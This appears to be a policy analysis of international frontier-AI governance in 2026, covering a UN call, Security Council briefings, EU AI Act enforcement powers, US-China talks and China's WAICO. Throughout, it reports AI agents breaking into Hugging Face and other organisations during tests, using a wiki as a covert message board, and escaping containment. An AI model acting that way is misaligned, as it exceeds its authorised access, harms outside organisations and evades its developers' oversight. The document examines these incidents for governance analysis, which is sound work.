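The signatories want companies to develop "transparent safety protocols" that include mandatory testing before deployment, and they want qualified independent evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". This is stronger language than governments usually address to companies, but it does not specify who would make the tests mandatory. Only a law can oblige a company to test its models, and the Call does not propose one. It also does not specify who decides what access is sufficient. A few days with the finished product would support very different conclusions from access to the model weights and training records.

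A duty to test models before deployment would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during a test, before the company had released the most capable of them. Such a duty could even lead to more tests of the same kind. Independent evaluators might have noticed that the test environment was weak, but only if they could examine how OpenAI ran its tests as well as the results.

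Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have scientific expertise and access to evaluation they can trust. Shared reporting is probably the most practical idea in the text. It requires no inspectors, and it could have helped Hugging Face learn sooner who had attacked it. But it depends on a common definition of a serious incident and on companies reporting incidents to their own governments.

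The furthest-reaching request is for UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. This is the closest that a large group of governments has come to asking for an agency. The wording is cautious, however. Members could explore creating an institution without ever creating one, and the request does not include enforcement. The institution could "enable verification" by sending its own inspectors, but also by certifying national ones or just publishing methods for others to use.

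The thresholds are defined by capability, whereas the treaties that would halt superintelligence set limits in FLOP, which an inspector can estimate before a training run begins. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as whether it could carry out a cyberattack alone. This fits the danger better because developers keep getting more capability out of the same compute. But nobody can measure a capability until the model exists, and the developer will normally know first. States would meet after a company had crossed a threshold, and only if the company or an evaluator told them. The institution's third function therefore depends on the testing and reporting that the Call asks of companies and governments.

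On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland published a list of the Call's 22 signatories. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Reports of 22 countries appear to be based on the number of names. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Call remained open to others, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

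As Stanciuc notes, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The list of 21 September includes none of the Security Council's five permanent members. It also only weakly supports the claim that countries without frontier companies are demanding a say, since eleven of the 20 countries are European, two are African and none is in Latin America. Støre and Stubb seem to have gathered the names quickly, so an absence in September does not prove that a government objected. That same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the United Kingdom would try to broker a global agreement during its G20 presidency. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers international governance, followed on 12 November. Three days earlier, France had hosted its own declaration, Élysée's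 *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

In Norway, Eriksen (2026) reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* that experts found the Call toothless, and quoted professor Morten Goodwin as saying that it had no real power. That is correct, since the text binds nobody. Its effect will depend on whether a signatory proposes the institution to the UN.

### What the Security Council heard

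On 23 September three company leaders and Bengio briefed a high-level meeting of the Council. They agreed that the risks were international but asked for different things.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also wanted fast incident reports and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn one another of new weaknesses. According to Xinhua, he said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as regulators do with new medicines. But a medicines regulator can reject a company's evidence, and Altman did not ask for anyone to have the power to reject OpenAI's.

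Amodei, the head of Anthropic, first asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second request was for systems that states could use to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's commitments. The third was for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that affect global security. Of the three executives' proposals, Amodei's was the closest to the verifying institution in the Call, although a group of states could run such a system without the UN.

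Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, and asked for the most disclosure. Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Outsiders could then work out how an incident happened without relying on the developer's summary. Attackers could also learn from published traces, so somebody would have to decide what to remove. Delangue was less worried about powerful AI itself than about its "asymmetry", meaning that a few companies and countries have it and the rest do not. Delangue's preferred remedy was more open-source AI, which is hard to combine with strict control of model weights.

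Bengio named catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control as threats that no country could contain alone. Like Altman and Amodei, he wanted a shared system for reporting incidents, and he stressed that it needs a common definition of an incident. He also called for international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

Incident reporting had the widest support, and a UN body could probably start it without a treaty. In Xinhua's account, no one asked for inspectors who could enter a company or stop a training run, so Altman's requests fell well short of the authority that OpenAI had described in 2023. Both chief executives told the Council that they would slow down if safety required it. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models within about a week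 of their first calls to "pace the frontier". The releases may have been safe, but the companies made that judgement themselves, and Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

### How much access an agency would have

Chesterman and Hall published their plan on 6 July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident. They want governments to draw up a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The agency would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for safety tests, evaluations, incident reports and monitoring. It would help governments build their own regulators, and give governments and companies a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. A network of national AI institutes already works on shared methods of measurement, so the agency could take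 over that work and open it to poorer countries.

The two scholars stress that the agency would not be a world government for AI and would not license every model. As they describe it, the agency would learn about frontier models mainly from what companies and governments chose to share. They mention no right to enter a laboratory or demand documents. Relying on voluntary sharing makes the agency much easier to set up, and the agency would be a large improvement for countries that now have no expertise. But voluntary sharing is a weak answer to the scholars' complaint that companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny, because a company that resists scrutiny could also decline to share.

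Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies rather than wait for a universal treaty. The United States and China could join later. They name the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan and South Korea as countries that could lead, along with the Gulf states. When the Call appeared eleven weeks later, only Germany and Singapore of those eight were on the list, as were Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates from the Gulf. The plan is also in some tension with the argument for it. The UN's great advantage, in their view, is that every country has a seat, and a coalition would have to earn that kind of legitimacy over time.

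Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, two American law professors, begin with the United States and China, which Chesterman and Hall would leave until later. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both countries. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, which appeared in the online journal Just Security on 18 November, argues that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit.

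Their model implies more access to companies than Chesterman and Hall's. An independent auditor has to look at evidence directly, and constraints on development apply before a company releases anything. To check compliance, the auditor would need to see at least some of what happens inside the company while it is building an AI system. The company's own reports would not be enough, since it could write them to suit itself.

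A simple example shows why the institution would need both to set standards and to verify them. Suppose that each of two countries values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country will keep its promise to hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds. Neither government is likely to trust the other that much on a promise alone, but a reliable audit could raise *p* far enough.

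The result changes if a country would rather win the race than share restraint. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Trump promised in his speech to the General Assembly to keep the American lead over China, which suggests such a preference. An audit then helps only if it catches a violation early enough for the other country to respond before the violator has gained anything.

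## The case for building on the European Commission's powers

A UN agency could inspect an AI company only if governments agreed to let it. The European Commission already has that right over companies that offer their largest models in the EU. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce the risks and, as a last resort, take the model off the European market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission believes it has "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the legal powers are in place but thinks the Commission's enforcers need more money, expertise and political support.

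### Why some look to Brussels

Much of the Commission's appeal is that it already exists. It has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, but no government can veto the evaluation. The Commission's inspectors already visit nuclear sites under the Euratom treaty, so outside checks on a sensitive technology are not new to EU governments.

The Commission also controls access to a market of about 450 million people. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 of the AI Act covers any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on that market. An American company can ignore a UN recommendation with little consequence, but it could lose its European customers if it ignores the Commission.

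### What the Act requires of the largest models

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Commission's July 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025) describe these risks as specific to the most advanced models and capable of significantly affecting the EU market. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

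That is less than a tenth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025, but some capable models, including DeepSeek-V3, still fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model anyway, on criteria that include its test results, its number of users and the tools it can operate. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, according to one of its question-and-answer pages. A company above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that there is none, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

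Article 52 then requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will. Developers plan the compute for a large run in advance, so the notice should usually arrive before training ends. The AI Act lets them carry on training without the Commission's permission, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would make them wait for written approval.

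Article 55 adds four continuing duties:

- The company must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among them, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.
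- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, "without undue delay".
- It must protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and attack.

These duties are general, so the Commission approved a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

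Neither the Act nor the Code sets a level of danger at which training must stop. Under the Code, each company defines the risks it considers acceptable and justifies its choice to the AI Office. A supporter of a ban on superintelligence would find this much too weak, because the Act regulates how carefully a company builds a very capable model but does not prohibit superintelligence itself.

The EU delayed other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that it moved the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025,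 and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, when the same company makes both the product and the model inside it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, new Articles 75a to 75d allow penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. That guide describes the new articles as covering model providers, but the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* refers to AI systems. The powers over the models themselves are in older articles, which the Omnibus did not change.

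### From a request for documents to a recall

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through programming interfaces, source code or other technical means |
| 93 | Order a company to meet its duties or reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

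The European Commission's *Article 92* (official text as amended to July 2026) lets the AI Office run an evaluation to check whether a company is following the rules when the documents the office has obtained are insufficient. The office may also run one to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing.

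The Act mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means", which left room for argument about how much a company had to show. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled much of that argument on 20 July. Access may include the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and everything the company's own employees can reach. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, because a company that could see what the evaluators were testing might train the model to pass.

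On paper, this is deeper access than Chesterman and Hall's proposed UN agency would have, and it does not depend on goodwill. But it is narrower than the access required under the Institute's draft treaty, because the implementing regulation lets the Commission examine a company's model but does not provide for searches for undeclared data centres.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Before making an order, it may hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The implementing regulation adds a faster route for emergencies. If the Commission finds signs of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings that could lead to a fine.

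The fines apply to intentional or negligent conduct. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company can be fined for breaking the rules, mishandling a request for information or failing to comply with other requests. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also lists misleading answers and refusing access to a model as grounds. For any company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion. A company has at least 21 days to respond after receiving preliminary findings.

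The cap is low compared with the fines of up to 7% of turnover that the Act allows for prohibited practices such as harmful manipulation. A developer that expected to win an enormous market by moving first might accept a 3% fine. Losing all its European sales would hurt it more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to talk before it uses these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues, which began in 2025, as "a first tool of choice". The Commission promises to continue these dialogues and to use its formal powers where dialogue proves insufficient.

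The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, most of them not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. The Commission would not confirm at the time whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request.

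The Commission took a sharper tone in September, after more news about OpenAI's agents. On the 5th, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said it had an incident report from OpenAI about this, but did not say when the report had arrived. On the 11th, researchers published details of an attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. That day, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told companies to get their models under control and raised the possibility of a recall. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

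A month later Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation into AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, names the Hugging Face incident and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had first reviewed documents that the companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient. In practice, the Commission does not have to rely on what companies choose to disclose, whereas the UN's scientific panel does.

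As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have issued a fine, ordered a recall or announced an evaluation under Article 92. Four months is a long time for the companies, though short for a regulator. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute calls the requests a necessary first step but says they are not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

Staff numbers help explain the pace. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that the evaluation unit had 36 people. That is about one for each company that received a request in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford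 computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. Outside experts can do some of the testing, but Commission staff still have to choose what to test and defend the results in court.

Europe has also had trouble getting access to some models at all. Cornelißen recalls that an American block on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed how quickly a model can become unavailable. By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Article 92 gives powers to the Commission, not ENISA, so this access seems to depend on the companies' agreement. The Commission has declined to say which versions of the companies' models are available in the EU. If American law forbade a developer to share its weights abroad, the developer could not comply with both that law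 and a formal demand for the weights from the Commission.

### What counts as a serious incident

OpenAI's agents have tested the Act's duty to report incidents more directly than any other part of it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, it did not report the one at RubyGems and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

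The difficulty is that an incident is serious under the Act only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The drafters wrote this definition for AI products such as medical devices and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face incident, and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. On that reading, about 700 agents could attack a company's computers, as OpenAI's did, without creating any duty to report.

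The Commission reads the definition more broadly. Its guidelines and the Code of Practice both include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI finds this reading convincing because the purpose of reporting is to tell regulators about dangers they could not otherwise see. But neither document binds a court, and a company that prefers the narrow reading could argue for it in court.

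LawAI suggests several changes that would not need a new institution. The AI Office could state explicitly that attacks by a model and some near misses count as reportable incidents. It could also be more lenient with companies that report everything, as aviation regulators are with pilots who report mistakes. Leniency would weaken deterrence somewhat but bring in more information, which is a reasonable trade while the AI Office knows so little about what happens inside the companies.

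### Models that never reach the European market

The Act's design as a product law is a larger problem than the definition of an incident. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* sets out. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should amend a related exemption for research, testing and development. That exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a test that the company planned to contain.

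The Commission says the duties cover a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This is fairly persuasive for a model that the company later sells in Europe, since nobody can assess the risks of training after the training is over. Some lawyers accept these duties but think the Commission can't enforce them until the model is launched. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models.

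Internal use is harder still. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that puts a model into service in its own systems may have placed it on the market, even if it doesn't sell the model separately. Purely internal processes are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts internal processes as placing a model on the market if they are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that ran its best model inside a Paris office might therefore come under the Act, but probably not if it ran the model only in California, for research that never reached Europe.

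This is a serious limitation for anyone worried about superintelligence, because recursive self-improvement would happen inside a laboratory, and a company could keep the models involved to itself for as long as they gave it an advantage. In the somewhat similar Hugging Face incident, the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Defenders can partly answer this objection, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part in the attack. LawAI argues that once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, a proper report had to cover every model that played a significant role. The Commission can also ask a company about internal models when the answers are relevant to a model it sells. But both approaches require a connection between the internal model and a released one, and a future incident might involve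 internal models alone. LawAI would extend the reporting duty to any model with a substantial impact in the EU, though it is unsure whether the current Act allows this.

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems that companies supply or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has duties for the public version. But the Commission could not examine a system that a defence ministry kept for itself, even if the ministry belonged to a member state.

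### Whether companies could leave

The Commission's strongest threat is to exclude a company from the EU market, but companies can also choose to leave. Sam Altman suggested in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming law, then withdrew the remark within days. In 2024 Meta declined to release in the EU a new model that could handle images as well as text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Companies are unlikely to leave entirely while European customers are worth more than the cost of compliance. They are more likely to withhold particular models, which costs them less.

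A recall does not threaten a company that has already kept its model out of Europe. It would also do little to protect Europeans, because an agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a computer in Graz whether or not the model is sold in Austria. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raises a related problem in Soares's article. A company can say that it has fixed a fault, or that it has shut down the model and moved to another one. Pandit wants regulators to specify measures to prevent a repeat, possibly including limits on internet access until the company has solved the problem.

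Published weights also weaken the threat, because a foreign developer can post a model online without having an office, staff or bank account in the EU. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that such developers face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the EU, and that regulators cannot verify what open-source developers declare about their compliance. The Commission could order a withdrawal, but people who had downloaded the weights would still have them. European companies that build products on the model would be easier to reach than its developer.

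Control over market access therefore gives the Commission the most power over companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which charge for access to models on their own servers and want European business. These companies are also among the closest to the frontier, so the power is considerable despite its gaps. It would be less effective against a government laboratory, or a company that believed superintelligence would be worth more than all its European sales.

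### How far Europe's rules travel

Supporters expect the EU's AI Act to affect companies and countries beyond the EU's borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this influence the Brussels effect. A company may follow European rules everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive, and other governments may copy the rules. The EU's 2016 data protection law led global companies to change their practices and Brazil to pass a similar law two years later.

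The commercial effect should be fairly strong for frontier models, because a developer usually serves the same weights to customers on every continent. A test it runs to satisfy the AI Office therefore also covers the model used in America and India. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* argues that the duties are valuable mainly because they work together: evaluations produce evidence, documentation lets regulators elsewhere use it, and incident reports add what happens after release. Some of its recommendations are for the international network of AI safety institutes, which could spread European methods without other countries adopting European law. A company can add a safeguard to only the European version of a chatbot, however, so some protections would spread less easily.

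The evidence that governments are copying the rules for large models is weaker. California's SB 53 also covers incidents and uses a compute threshold, but its threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. Three of its four categories of reportable incident apply only if physical harm has already occurred. LawAI recommends that California drop that requirement, so that an escape or an autonomous cyberattack would count even if nobody was hurt. California may have drawn on the EU's rules, but legislators facing the same companies could have written similar ones independently.

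Article 78(5) also lets European regulators share some of what they learn with their American counterparts, and LawAI thinks the EU's incident reports could become the starting point for the global standards that OpenAI has requested. Other countries would benefit from this without having any control over it. Kenya, which signed the Call for an international institution, could read the results of a European evaluation if the Commission released them, but it could not order one or vote on the rules.

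## The case for agreements among a few powerful states

The European Commission can threaten a developer with the loss of its European customers, but the American and Chinese governments have authority over most of the leading developers. With a suitable law, either government could order a domestic laboratory to stop a training run. Supporters of a small agreement would therefore begin with these two governments and the few others whose cooperation is essential to a rule on frontier AI.

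### Why begin with so few

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in a large sample of the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Factories in Taiwan make nearly all the leading AI chips. They depend on machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and the chips need memory that comes mostly from South Korea. Six governments therefore have power over almost everything a developer needs to train a frontier model, at least until China can make comparable chips on its own.

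Small groups also reach agreement more easily. Suppose that each government has a 95% chance of accepting a particular text, whatever the others do. Two governments will both accept it about 90% of the time, six about 74% of the time, and sixty-five less than 4% of the time. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has 65 members and decides by consensus, has not produced a treaty since its talks on a nuclear test ban ended in 1996. This calculation exaggerates the problem for most treaties, which can take effect without every country. But any agreement on frontier AI needs the United States and China, and adding 191 other governments does not make those two more likely to accept.

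Supporters can also point to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. After years of failed talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom settled the text in under two weeks in Moscow, and more than a hundred other states later joined. France and China refused to join, and both later tested weapons in the atmosphere. The three founders could detect most such tests from outside each other's territory, so they did not need inspectors. A training run inside a data centre is much harder to detect from abroad, so a quick agreement on AI is less likely to include a verifiable ban.

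### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

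President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". In this American usage, "super intelligence" covers all AI.

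So far, the dialogue only convenes states. The channel lets governments share information, but it falls well short of verification because each government decides what to tell the other and the recipient has no right to check it.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American attack, and a prompt message from Washington could have explained that nobody had ordered it. But Washington would first have had to learn the cause from OpenAI, so the channel also depends on companies reporting incidents quickly to their own governments.

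As of 17 November, the United States and China had not announced who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

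In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the next round of talks to include exchanges of good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of them. China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed this work. Shared testing methods would move the dialogue towards setting standards. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, also says that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

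Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. One version covers "any military decisions", while the other covers only "major" operations, which a human should approve before they begin. The second is much narrower, because a commander could approve a campaign once and leave the rest to machines. Either version would go further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

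China's official account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed "superintelligence" without going into what it meant. Neither government has published a text that a third party could use to judge whether either is keeping its word.

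The bargain does not cover chips. The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on them three days before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists export controls among the main unresolved disputes. Leaving chips out limits what the two countries can agree on about AI, because compute is the part of the technology that outsiders can most easily count. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

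On a more favourable reading, the dialogue gives officials a reason to keep meeting. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in September, but reported that analysts think the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Officials who already know each other would also find it easier to negotiate a stricter agreement after a serious accident.

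### Testing models together

Another group of governments has done more of the technical work. They launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

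The members compare their methods for testing models through joint exercises, in which several institutes run the same tests on a model and work out why their results differ. One institute may word a question differently, allow the model more attempts or give it better tools. These details matter to any future agreement. If a British institute finds that a model can carry out a cyberattack alone and a Japanese institute finds that it cannot, governments cannot reliably tell whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.

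The network's work is standard-setting, and it would make verification easier later. But the network cannot make a company hand over a model. Each institute relies on its own country's laws or, more often, on voluntary agreements with developers.

France's Paris Call for AI safety and security came on 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Such a declaration can commit governments politically and help them agree on common standards, but it cannot give an inspector a legal right to enter a laboratory. The Paris Call therefore belongs among the arrangements that convene states and encourage standards.

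### The organisation in Shanghai

China has also founded a body of its own, though with far more members than a small club. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the ceremony.

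Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. SESEC, a European office that follows technical standards in China, lists 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Vietnam, Ethiopia and South Africa. Sixteen are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the EU or the G7. The members have roughly two fifths of the world's population, though a Chinese estimate puts the share at nearly half.

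Under the founding agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create working groups. SESEC lists three priorities:

- Help developing countries gain AI skills and technology, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy.
- Match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and support open-source development.
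- Support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact.

Neither the ministry nor SESEC mentions inspections, access to models or penalties. The emphasis on national sovereignty makes such powers unlikely, and a working group created by the Council could not by itself require a member to let inspectors in. WAICO can convene states and help them use AI, and it may also set standards. When China proposed the organisation, a Chinese official said it would begin with technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The official also said any willing government could join.

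China argues that rules on AI should come from broad consultation and that poorer countries need help to catch up. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. The argument has force, because a government with few data centres and hardly any AI researchers may reasonably care more about training and affordable services than about superintelligence. Western countries have also talked about sharing the benefits of AI, but they have mostly designed their forums around the interests of countries with advanced industries.

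Western doubts about WAICO concern dependence on China. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad, and asks whether members with limited technology will end up adopting Chinese standards. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese models and runs its public services on Chinese cloud computing would find it hard to switch, even if every member had an equal vote. Western suppliers can create the same dependence, so this is more a reason to watch how WAICO works in practice than to reject it. A more basic problem for controlling frontier models is that WAICO offers no outside check on China's own developers.

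### A US-led body with China in it

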